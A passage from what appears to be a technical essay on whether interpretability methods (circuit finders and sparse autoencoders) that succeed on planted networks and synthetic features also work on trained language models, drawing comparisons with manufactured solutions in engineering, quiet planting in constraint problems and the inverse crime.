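The three versions of plain EAP suggest that the second explanation accounts for part of the disagreement. They differ only in what they patch in: an activation from another input, the average activation or a learned constant. On the planted network, their AUROC scores were 0.73, 0.78 and 0.77. On GPT-2, the first had a CMD of 0.03 and the others about 0.3. MIB computes faithfulness by patching in activations from another input, so the first version has the advantage of using the same operation as the test, as Mueller and colleagues expected. AUROC involves no patching, so it gives no such advantage. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit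 for finding circuits, also warns that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of methods.

If we leave out exact patching and the two versions of EAP that patch in a constant, the planted ranking agrees much better with the rankings on both trained models, with a correlation of 0.71 for GPT-2 and 0.70 for Qwen. Dropping cases that fit poorly can easily improve agreement, and only seven methods remain. But we had a reason to distrust the comparison for those two versions of EAP before we looked at the correlation.

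Backup components give another reason for caution about faithfulness. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) examined the name movers in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit. Patching heads without controlling for backups made the backup name movers appear more important than the primary ones, with effects of 0.74 and 0.14, because the backups took over when the primary heads lost their signal. Holding some later heads at their usual values prevented this and reversed the order, with effects of 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the primary heads. The MIB experiment patched edges instead of heads, so the same mistake may not have occurred there. But exact patching had the best CMD for this same task and model, and a good CMD would not have revealed such a mistake.

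Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested faithfulness directly on ten networks from InterpBench. They made altered versions of each known circuit by swapping some of its components for others, keeping the size the same. They then checked whether the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was also the one that more often gave the same answers as the full network on new inputs. When they patched in activations from other inputs, the worse of two altered circuits scored higher in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the network. When one of the two was the known circuit, the error rate was between 0% and 9.3%, and the errors usually involved circuits that behaved almost identically. Patching in zeros was far less reliable, with error rates of up to 77% in these comparisons.

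Faithfulness is a decent guide to circuit quality on planted networks if the researcher patches in activations from other inputs. It did worse on trained models. Geng and colleagues ran ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and edge-level subnetwork probing on four tasks and compared pairs of circuits found by the same method. The worse circuit scored better on faithfulness in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

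"Worse" here means that the circuit agreed less often with the model's answers. A circuit can match those answers without using the model's mechanism, so these error rates don't measure how often faithfulness scores a false circuit above a true one. They do show that faithfulness scores can be wrong even about behaviour, which researchers can check without knowing the true circuit.

### Newer methods and higher scores

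Three teams submitted eight circuit-finding methods to the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, a competition based on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports no planted-network scores for the leading entries, so the results don't establish whether methods that improve on trained models also recover known circuits better.

One team averaged the results of several EAP variants and a mask-learning method, and got the best CPR on the indirect-object task, with 2.43 for GPT-2 and 1.88 for Qwen. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, improved the choice of edges after EAP-IG had scored them. They recalculated the scores on resampled data and discarded edges whose effect changed sign. Their CMD was 0.02 for GPT-2 and 0.01 for Qwen, but 0.45 for Llama on multiple-choice questions, where plain EAP had 0.09.

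The third team scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. Like exact patching, this worked very well on GPT-2 and badly on Qwen, with CMDs of 0.02 and 0.57. A good result on one trained model may therefore be a poor guide to results on another. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, because the best method depended on the metric.

In 2026, Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr) took first place on MIB's leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way to learn one ranking of components that works for circuits of every size. At each training step, MAttr picks a size at random, patches the components that rank too low to fit in a circuit of that size, and adjusts the ranking so that the network keeps its original answer.

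Arora and colleagues criticise CPR, the metric on which they lead. Faithfulness has no upper limit, so very high values at some circuit sizes can hide failures at others. CPR also gives small circuits little weight. Circuits with less than a tenth of the edges account for only about a tenth of the score, and those with more than half account for half. CMD weights sizes in the same way, so a good score on either metric may be weak evidence about the small circuits that researchers could hope to understand.

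Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that MAttr's circuits for GPT-2's indirect-object task greatly overshot the full model's performance. Their own method, JuntaLearner, which patches groups of heads together to catch joint effects, beat MAttr's published circuits on CMD in MIB's public test. A circuit that recovers five times the model's preference for the right answer omits the components that normally reduce that preference, and a correct answer key would have to include them.

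## Do methods that recover planted features find real ones?

A circuit shows which heads and MLPs matter for a task, but not what information they pass to one another. To learn that, researchers look for features, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They can test an SAE without building a network by generating artificial activations from a known list of features. Most SAEs recover only part of the list. On trained models, where there is no such list, SAEs have trouble beating simple baselines and random controls.

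### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers and has to carry three features. The network can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. A later layer can estimate a feature's strength by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. If only A is active, with strength 1, the dot products with A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative values to zero gives the correct strengths. If A and B are both active, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the layer gets the right features at half their strength. If all three are active, the activation is (0, 0), the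 same as when none are. Superposition therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

A researcher sees only the activations and has to work back to the three directions. An SAE attempts this in two steps:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the activation, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The entries of z are called latents, and each column of W_dec is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises the average of

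‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises latent activity. Without the penalty, the SAE could use latents that point both ways along the two axes, since these can also reconstruct every activation. The penalty favours a latent that points along B, because it reconstructs B with an activity of 1, while the axis latents require 0.5 and 0.87, a total of 1.37.

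The penalty can also favor a wrong answer. If A and B always occur together, their sum has length 1, so the penalty is 1 for a single latent that represents the pair and 2 for two separate latents, and the SAE will merge them. Hierarchies cause a related problem called absorption. Every golden retriever is a dog, so an SAE can reduce its total activity if its "golden retriever" latent also adds the "dog" direction while its "dog" latent stays at zero. Anyone using the "dog" latent to detect dogs will then miss the retrievers.

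Newer designs control sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps only the k most active latents for each input, while BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct the activation from its first few latents alone, which pushes general concepts into those latents.

### How many planted directions come back

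In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them to make each artificial activation. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, using numbers that nobody knows for a real model. They compared each planted direction with the closest latent's direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two directions are the same.

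When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a similarity above 0.8, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none. These three SAEs still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which researchers would normally consider fairly good. TopK's success shows that the directions could be found from the data, so the others failed because of their design or training.

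In a more realistic version, the most common features occurred in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about 3 per million. All four SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. For some purposes, the SAEs are better than these percentages suggest, since the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences and the most common 43% for almost 99%. But someone looking for the cause of a rare behaviour may need one of the features that the SAEs missed.

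Korznikov and colleagues made their features independent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, added correlations and a hierarchy. Their standard data set has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. The hierarchy places 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. A child feature can be active only if its parent is, and only one child of each parent can be active at once, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because a real language model probably has more features than any SAE has latents.

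Each latent was scored as a detector of its closest planted feature using F1, which is 1 when there are no misses or false alarms. Matryoshka SAEs did best, reaching about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974, so most of what the SAEs missed was present in the activations. Allowing more latents to be active reduced misses but increased false alarms.

Stronger correlations between features improved reconstruction and slightly lowered F1, as one would expect if SAEs merge features that occur together. Reconstruction was an even more misleading guide to feature recovery for matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. They reconstructed the activations best but recovered features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed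 the activations even better and recovered features even more poorly, apparently because they were fitting accidental overlaps between directions.

Different SAE designs did best in the two tests. Matryoshka SAEs did best in SynthSAEBench but badly in the test by Korznikov and colleagues. TopK SAEs did best in that test, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not include them in their comparison. The hierarchy may not fully explain the difference, because Matryoshka SAEs kept their lead when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the hierarchy's depth. The SAEs in the two tests also had different ratios of latents to features.

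### Locating a variable in a trained model

The MIB benchmark has one track for comparing circuit finders and another for methods that locate a causal variable, an intermediate value that a model may compute on the way to its answer. For example, a model adding 17 and 25 may store whether it has to carry a one. If researchers replace the part of the activation that stores this with the same part from 30 + 47, which needs no carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of swaps that have the predicted effect.

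Mueller and colleagues compared several ways of choosing what to swap. Some select latents from a ready-made SAE or entries of the activation vector, which they call neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new directions for the variable. The table gives average scores over all layers, with the best layer in brackets. In the multiple-choice task, the variable is the position of the right answer in the list of options.

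| What is swapped | Answer position, Gemma-2 | Answer position, Llama-3.1 | Carry, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 76 (88) | 74 (84) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Selected vector entries | 63 (80) | 69 (82) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Selected SAE latents | 54 (70) | 55 (67) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |

SAEs usually lost to DAS, which is unsurprising because they are trained without information about the target variable. The classifiers trained on labels also beat them on planted features. Losing to plain vector entries is more damaging, since researchers train SAEs to get something better than those entries. However, the score doesn't penalise a method for swapping many entries at once, and in some layers of the multiple-choice task even swapping the whole vector worked, so the result doesn't mean that a single entry represents the answer's position. All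 the methods did badly at finding the carry in Gemma's addition, perhaps because Gemma adds numbers without using one.

### Features in networks that learned nothing

A common way to judge SAEs on trained models is to ask a language model to explain each latent from the text that activates it. The language model then uses its explanation to predict where else the latent will be active. If the predictions are accurate, the latent seems to stand for something understandable.

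In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to the Pythia family of language models and to copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), and the gap was wider in small models. But the scores fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each word, so the procedure can detect a complete lack of consistent structure.

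A random network can produce understandable features because it preserves some of the structure of its input. If an activation is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of features and D contains their directions, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which has the same features in new directions. An SAE can then find a latent for a particular word, and a language model can easily explain it. The latents from random networks did respond mostly to one or a few tokens, whereas those from the trained model responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

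Even a random network carries information about which word it received, so a latent for a single word isn't a false discovery. But the network did not learn this feature, so finding it isn't evidence of what training produced. Researchers can use planted features to see what a method misses, but they also need its results on a random network, which has learned nothing, as a baseline for telling how much of a high score is due to training.

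Korznikov and colleagues applied the same idea to the SAE itself by fixing its output directions at random values and training only the rest. In one comparison, a single latent from this SAE predicted concepts such as a person's profession with an accuracy of 0.70, the same as a latent from a fully trained SAE. The fixed SAE was worse at editing facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language its people speak. It scored 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74 for the fully trained SAE.

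In a milder version, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. This SAE matched or beat the fully trained one at editing facts, and its latents were almost as easy to explain (0.88 against 0.90). But the limit is looser than it sounds, and the SAE could have learned a good deal within it. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to a random vector can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature at right angles to that vector, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

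Korznikov and colleagues criticize how researchers evaluate SAEs, but they don't conclude that SAEs find nothing real. Heap and colleagues say that trained models clearly yield some features that come from learned computation. They also cite earlier work on chess, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

### Using planted features to check the metrics

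Researchers can also use planted features to test the metrics they apply to trained models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data and added a perfect one built from the planted features. Any sound metric should rank the perfect SAE first.

Spurious correlation removal, a metric in the standard suite SAEBench, scored 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above one that matched the planted directions perfectly. The metric starts with a deliberately biased classifier, such as one trained on examples in which every doctor is a man, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the researcher ablates the latents most associated with gender. When Chanin ablated 500 latents instead of the usual 10, SAEs that matched the planted directions better tended to score worse, with a correlation of −0.64.

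Sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents predict a concept, did much better. Its correlation with the true match was between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks involving features the SAEs could be expected to learn. But on a real model, random directions did as well as trained ones in this kind of test. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that some latents will match a concept by chance when there are tens of thousands to choose from. The planted SAEs had only 4,096. A metric can therefore pass a planted test and still fail to separate learned directions from random ones in a trained model.

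Metrics on trained models are also noisy. Chanin trained four similar SAEs three times each on a language model, and only seven of 34 metrics reliably distinguished them. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, which is a poor predictor of recovery on planted data. Chanin also cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that two runs of the same SAE on the same data share only about 30% of their features. Synthetic data show much more clearly whether a small design change helped, but only for synthetic features.

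### Are real features like the planted ones?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard their benchmark as a minimum requirement. SAEs assume that features are directions that add together. The benchmark satisfies this assumption by construction, so an SAE that fails on it is unlikely to succeed on a language model. For the same reason, critics can't blame these failures on features that aren't directions.

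The argument is persuasive if the synthetic data are easier than real activations in every way that matters, but they may not be. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the features nearly random directions, whereas training might arrange features that often occur together so that they interfere less. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, and that some may not be single directions. The benchmark does reproduce several patterns seen in language models: Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations poorly but find good features, matching pursuit does the reverse, and classifiers trained on labels outperform SAEs. They recommend using the benchmark to develop and diagnose SAEs, then checking promising designs on real models.

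A more basic challenge is to superposition itself. The idea became popular partly because individual neurons, the hidden units inside MLPs, seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that superposition is the wrong explanation for such neurons in InceptionV1, the image model used in much of the early research. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same training data and model size. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, these changes should not have removed it. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and its best evidence on this point comes from an image model.

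Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found something similar in language models by looking at both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password cracker John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, but adds the token "John" for both. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, so a neuron shared by two unrelated concepts would tend to add both whenever it was active. Shone and Dunlap found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

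Even if individual neurons are readable, there may be too many to follow. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, reports that keeping only a language model's strongest neurons on each token, about 8% of those in use, raises its loss by 2.9%. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that this figure comes from one model and applies the same limit on loss to 23 others. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold.

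Explanations of neurons need a random control for the same reason that explanations of SAE latents do. Tigges and colleagues include baselines with random directions. In practical tests in Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, but classifiers trained on labelled examples usually detected harmful text better than neurons did.

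Even if every neuron has a single function, the residual stream will contain superposition. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, all of which write to a stream with 768 dimensions, so their output directions must overlap. The SynthSAEBench data imitate the residual stream, so their superposition could still be realistic. But if the neurons' output directions are the features, researchers can read them directly from the network's weights and don't need an SAE to find them.

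## When can a planted problem stand in for a natural one?

Scores on planted networks and planted features have only sometimes predicted how well interpretability methods do on trained models. Engineers have much less trouble with manufactured solutions, even when the invented solution looks nothing like a real flow. This is because engineers and interpretability researchers change different things in their tests.

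### What the tester changes

A manufactured solution, such as Roache's for Burgers' equation, changes only the source term and the starting and boundary values. The program treats every other term as it would in a real problem.

For a linear equation, such as the one for the heated bar, we can see why the result carries over. After dividing the bar into cells, the program solves a system of equations:

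A u = b

Here u is the list of temperatures, A contains the program's arithmetic for the derivatives, and b contains the source term and the starting and boundary values. The exact solution U doesn't quite satisfy this system, because the arithmetic only approximates the derivatives. It leaves the truncation error τ, so A U = b + τ. Subtracting this equation from the first gives

A (u − U) = −τ

The program's error, u − U, therefore depends only on A and τ. A different solution changes τ but not A, and a Taylor expansion shows how fast τ should shrink for any smooth solution. If the scheme is stable, the error shrinks at the same rate. So if a program reaches the right order on a manufactured solution that exercises every term, it should also reach it on a real problem with a smooth solution. For nonlinear equations, A depends on the solution, so the argument is less exact.

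Testing a circuit finder on a planted network doesn't change the circuit finder, but it replaces the whole network being analyzed. The planted network may differ from the natural one in how many features it has, how much they overlap, and whether it contains backup components. No theory relates a circuit finder's errors on one network to its errors on another.

| | Manufactured solution | Planted network |
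|---|---|---|
| What the tester changes | The source term and the starting and boundary values | The weights, and with them the algorithm |
| What stays the same | The program and all other terms of the equations | The interpretability tool |
| What theory predicts | How fast the error shrinks | Usually nothing |

### Three claims a good score might support

A researcher whose tool does well on planted networks might want to conclude any of the following:

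- The tool's program has no bugs.
- The method works when its assumptions hold.
- Its assumptions hold in trained networks.

An SAE assumes that features are directions that add together and that few are active at once. If it recovers every planted direction, its code probably has no serious bugs, at least in the parts that the test used. The result is also evidence that the method works on features of this kind. How widely this evidence applies depends on the range of cases tried. The TopK SAE that recovered almost all of the equally common features missed more than half when some were rare, although both data sets satisfied its assumptions.

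Neither result is evidence that a language model's features are directions, because the tester chose to make the planted features directions. An SAE could get a perfect score even if no trained network had such features.

A failure can be more informative than a success, because it points to a faulty program or to a method that does not work even under ideal conditions. If the test uses a network trained to follow an algorithm, a failure may also mean that the answer key is wrong.

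Engineers would call checking an SAE's code for bugs verification, and checking whether trained networks satisfy the SAE's assumptions validation. They can often use mathematics to determine whether a method works when its assumptions hold, as with Lax's theorem for linear problems. Interpretability researchers mostly have to test this experimentally, so they need planted cases that are typical of the natural cases satisfying the same assumptions. Physicists and computer scientists have studied when planting produces typical cases.

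### How planting biases a sample

Computer scientists often compare solvers on random puzzles. In graph colouring, the solver must give each point of a network one of q colours so that no two linked points have the same colour. A random network may have no valid colouring, and finding out can take impractically long. A tester who wants a puzzle with a known solution can plant one by colouring the points at random and then adding links only between points of different colours.

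Unfortunately, this favours puzzles with many solutions. Let P(G) be the probability of getting puzzle G by ordinary random generation, Z(G) its number of solutions, and E[Z] the average number of solutions. Suppose the tester picks a solution at random and then picks a puzzle that fits it. A puzzle with 99 solutions can arise in 99 ways, and a puzzle with one solution in only one way. If every solution fits equally many puzzles, planting therefore produces G with probability

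P(G) × Z(G) / E[Z]

Suppose half of all puzzles have 1 solution and half have 99, so the average is 50. Planting then produces a 99-solution puzzle with probability 0.5 × 99/50, or 99%. A solver that works only on puzzles with many solutions would succeed on 99% of the planted puzzles but only half of the ordinary ones.

The bias can be far worse in large problems. *Statistical physics of inference* (2015), a review that gives a version of this formula for magnetic systems, describes a case in which rare instances dominate the average. For example, suppose one puzzle in 20 has e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as many solutions as each of the others. Planting would then produce one of the other puzzles only about once in 25 million tries.

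Planting can also leave clues to the answer. In the satisfiability problem, the solver assigns true or false to many variables. Each constraint lists values for three of them, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and at least one must match the solver's assignment. There are eight such constraints on x, y and z, and the planted solution violates only the one that lists the opposite of all three planted values. Of the other seven, four list x's planted value and three list the opposite. Given enough constraints, you could guess most of the planted solution by counting which value is listed more often for each variable.

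### Quiet planting

Krzakala and Zdeborová (2009) showed in *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* that the bias sometimes vanishes. In graph colouring, the number of links a point has doesn't depend on its planted colour, so counting links reveals nothing about that colour. If the graph also has few enough links, the number of colourings, Z(G), is about equal to its average, E[Z], on a logarithmic scale for almost all graphs of that kind. Z(G)/E[Z] then varies too little to change what a typical graph looks like. Krzakala and Zdeborová call this quiet planting.

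A planted colouring puzzle can be as hard as a natural one or much easier, depending on the average number of links per point, which the tester chooses. When there are enough colours and the average is low, planted graphs are statistically equivalent to ordinary random graphs, and the planted colouring is one of many. Past a threshold, the planted colouring and its close variants outnumber all other colourings together, so the equivalence ends. With still more links, ordinary random graphs have no valid colouring, while the planted graph keeps its hidden one. None of the solvers that Krzakala and Zdeborová tried could find it in a reasonable time. Once the average exceeds (q − 1)², where q is the number of colours, even simple methods find the hidden colouring. For five colours, that threshold is 16 links per point.

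They checked the equivalence by running one solver on a planted and an ordinary graph, each with 100,000 points and five colours, and saw no difference in how it progressed. Their argument used methods from physics, and the rigorous proof available at the time covered a smaller range (up to 3.83 links per point for three colours). *The replica symmetric phase of random constraint satisfaction problems* (2018) later proved exactly where quiet planting stops working for a broad class of problems. Researchers still use the idea in proofs. For example, *Gibbs Sampling in the Shattered Phase by Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (2026) derives properties of ordinary random problems by first proving them for planted ones.

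The original approach did not cover random satisfiability, where the constraints favour one value of a variable over the other. *Reweighted belief propagation and quiet planting for random K-SAT* (2012) describes a way to cover it by giving some solutions more weight than others.

The physicists do not discuss neural networks, but their work suggests a test for planted ones. In their detection problem, an observer receives either a planted or an ordinary instance, with equal probability, and has to tell which it is. An observer could easily recognise a Tracr-compiled network by its many zero weights, and might recognise an InterpBench network by its small gradients. Planting is not quiet in either case, and the difference matters most when the tool being tested depends on it, as edge attribution patching depends on gradients.

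Passing the detection test would not be enough. *Statistical physics of inference* emphasises that, when the solver's model matches the one used for planting, the planted solution has the same large-scale properties as one drawn at random from all the puzzle's solutions. Similarly, an algorithm planted in a network should be one that ordinary training tends to produce. To check this, researchers would need a sample of the algorithms that training produces, which is what they hope interpretability methods will provide.

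### Planted problems for a quantum machine

Even without quiet planting, a planted benchmark can be useful if the tester understands what makes it hard. In *Probing for quantum speedup in spin glass problems with planted solutions*, Hen, Job and colleagues (2015) tested the D-Wave Two, a machine with 503 working quantum bits built to solve optimisation problems, to see whether its running time grew more slowly with problem size than that of ordinary algorithms.

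The variables in these problems are spins, which can be +1 or −1. Each link between two spins requires them to be either equal or opposite, and the solver tries to satisfy as many links as possible, counting stronger links for more. Physicists call such a system a spin glass when its links are a random mixture that no arrangement of spins can fully satisfy. Earlier tests used random problems, so researchers needed an exact solver to find the right answer, and exact solvers soon need too much computation as the problems grow.

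Hen and colleagues instead began with a random arrangement of spins, which served as the planted solution. They drew random loops through the machine's network of links, set every link in each loop to agree with the arrangement, then reversed one link per loop. No arrangement can now satisfy every link in a loop, and the planted one violates only one, so no other arrangement does better on any loop. The planted arrangement is therefore also optimal for all the loops added together.

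Hen and colleagues could tune the difficulty by changing the number of loops per spin, and problems were hardest at about 0.17 loops per spin. With fewer loops, the loops rarely overlap and a solver can deal with them separately. With many more, the loops tend to cancel one another's conflicts. The D-Wave had no advantage on the hardest problems, but Hen and colleagues couldn't rule one out on easier problems with 0.4 or more loops per spin. Testing only one of these settings would have led to a different conclusion about the machine.

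Among 100 of the largest problems with 0.4 loops per spin, the number of solutions did not affect difficulty. A bias towards problems with many solutions therefore doesn't always make a benchmark easier.

But planting caused another problem. Where loops overlapped, their link strengths added up, and Hen and colleagues had to scale all the links down to fit the machine's limits. This left many links weaker than the machine's control errors, so the D-Wave may sometimes have correctly solved a different problem from the one they planted. Another team soon tested similar problems without such weak links, and the D-Wave did much better.

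A planted problem can also be hard for reasons that don't apply to natural ones. *Computational hardness of spin-glass problems with tile-planted solutions* (Perera, Hamze and colleagues, 2019) reports sharp changes in difficulty as the mix of building blocks in the planted problems varied, and traces them to magnetic ordering in the harder problems. A benchmark may therefore match natural problems in average difficulty but still favor different solvers.

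### The inverse crime

In an inverse problem, researchers infer the cause of their measurements, such as the position of a mirror from a reflected wave. They often test their methods on artificial data whose cause they know. The mathematicians David Colton and Rainer Kress coined the term "inverse crime" for using the same model to generate and invert the data.

Wirgin (2004), in *The inverse crime*, analyses cases simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose a quantity p produces the measurement d = p + 0.5p², but a researcher's method assumes d = p. If p is 0.4, the measurement is 0.48, so the method returns 0.48, which is 20% too high. Test data generated with the assumed model would have given a measurement of 0.4, and the method would have been exactly right. The test would have shown that the program works when d = p, but not that the assumption was wrong.

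An inverse crime can also arise from the way a computer represents the problem. *Generalized sampling* (2013), citing Kaipio and Somersalo among others, describes an example from imaging. The researcher assumes that the unknown image consists of pixels and replaces an integral over the image with a sum over the same pixels. The artificial data then fit the reconstruction program perfectly but poorly approximate what an instrument would record.

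Wirgin defends the inverse crime for some purposes, such as revealing when a measurement has more than one possible cause. Even if the method uses the correct model, d = p + 0.5p², a measurement of 0.48 could come from p = 0.4 or p = −2.4. In the mirror example, positions half a wavelength apart reflect a single-frequency wave identically, and Wirgin shows that measuring at more than one frequency can resolve this ambiguity. Wirgin also objects that using unconnected models makes the answers less accurate. This is true, but if the real world differs from the model, the tester needs to know about that loss of accuracy.

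*EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of methods for imaging the inside of a body from electrical measurements on its surface, suggests starting with a noise-free test that uses the same model to generate the data and to reconstruct the image. A failure at this stage points to a fault in the program. For later tests, the review recommends an independent model or, at the very least, a much finer mesh that is not simply a subdivision of the original. Current work follows this advice to varying degrees. *AdjointFlow* (2026) describes a learned method trained on wave-scattering data from an eighth-order scheme and tested on data from fourth- and sixth-order schemes, which differed by up to 10%.

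Interpretability researchers can commit a version of the inverse crime, although neither Wirgin nor the benchmark builders describe it. Gupta and colleagues planted most of the circuits in InterpBench by training on interchange interventions, then tested methods such as ACDC that find circuits by patching. Their training, unlike ordinary training, also discouraged components outside the circuit from affecting the answer. A patching method that does well on InterpBench has therefore recovered structure that they defined and enforced by patching.

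Some evidence suggests that using patching to plant InterpBench's circuits did not greatly inflate the scores of tools that also use patching. ACDC, one such tool, usually did at least as well on networks compiled by Tracr, which involves no patching, as on InterpBench's networks, though the Tracr networks may be easier for other reasons. CircuitLasso, which uses regression instead of patching, made about as many errors on InterpBench as the patching methods did. Researchers could make such checks routine by planting circuits with one kind of operation and testing tools that use another.

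Tests of SAEs on artificial activations are an even clearer case, because the testers generate the data from the model that SAEs assume. By the imaging review's standard, SAEs that recover few features from such data have failed the first test.

### When a manufactured solution has to be realistic

Engineers can ignore realism when they use manufactured solutions to look for bugs, but it matters for some other uses, such as testing a method of solution verification. One such method is the comparison of two grids that gave an error estimate for the heated bar. That estimate is accurate only if the error has already begun to shrink at the predicted rate. On a given grid, this may be true for a smooth invented solution and false for a real flow with a thin layer of rapid change near a wall. A test on the smooth solution would then overstate the estimator's accuracy on the real flow.

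Exact formulas are too rare and too simple to supply many realistic test cases. Engineers can instead compare an estimate with a run on a very fine grid. But Roy, Phillips and colleagues (2011) point out in *Discretization Error Estimation and Exact Solution Generation* that engineers usually don't know how accurate that run is. Realistic manufactured solutions avoid both problems.

Tests of turbulence models also need realistic solutions because many of these models switch between formulas in different parts of a flow. An invented flow that does not resemble a real one near a wall may activate the wrong formulas, so we would learn little from the test about how the program handles the model in practice.

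How realistic a planted problem must be therefore depends on what the test is meant to find out. A program either contains a particular bug or does not, whatever problem it is solving, but an error estimator's accuracy depends on the solution. Circuit finders and SAEs are more like error estimators, since their accuracy varies from network to network.

### Manufacturing a solution close to a real one

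The Method of Nearby Problems takes realism further by building the planted problem from the natural one. Roy and Sinclair (2008), in *On the Generation of Exact Solutions for Evaluating Numerical Schemes*, describe six steps:

1. Run the program on the real problem.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the result.
3. Put the curve into the equations and calculate the source term that makes it an exact solution.
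4. Run the program on the modified problem, using the same grid.
5. Subtract the curve from the new result to get the exact error on the modified problem.
6. Use this error as an estimate of the error on the real problem.

We can try this on the heated bar. The ten-cell run gave 36.65 degrees in the middle, and the exact answer is 37.27. A half sine wave that shrinks slightly too fast passes through every temperature the program calculated. To make this curve an exact solution, we add a source term that removes a little heat, equal to 1.7% of the diffusion term. On the modified equation, the program gives 36.01 degrees in the middle, while the curve gives 36.65. The program's error on the nearby problem is therefore 0.64 degrees, close to its true error of 0.62 on the original.

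The engineer can also use the size of the source term to judge whether the modified problem is close to the original. If the programmer had entered half the correct value of α, the fitted curve would cool at about half the proper rate. The source term would then have to be about half as large as the diffusion term, which is too large for the two problems to be close.

Finding a good fit is harder in practice. Roy, Raju and Hopkins (2007), in *Estimation of Discretization Errors using the Method of Nearby Problems*, fitted solutions with a shock using smoothly joined pieces of polynomials, after a single polynomial had worked poorly. They show that raising the single polynomial's degree brought the curve closer to the computed solution but made the source term larger, because the equations also depend on the curve's derivatives. A curve can therefore be close to the computed solution without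 solving a nearby problem.

Roy and Sinclair extended the method to two dimensions, with mixed results. For one heat problem, the estimates were poor because the error in the fit was as large as the numerical error they wanted to estimate. A better fit, based on a finer grid, fixed this. For a simulated fluid in a box with a sliding lid, the largest error in their estimate for the horizontal velocity was 66%, against 33% for the usual method of comparing two grids. The 66% fell to 8% when they removed a damping term from the program for the nearby run. However, they judged the estimates against a solution on a much finer grid, which an engineer would not normally have.

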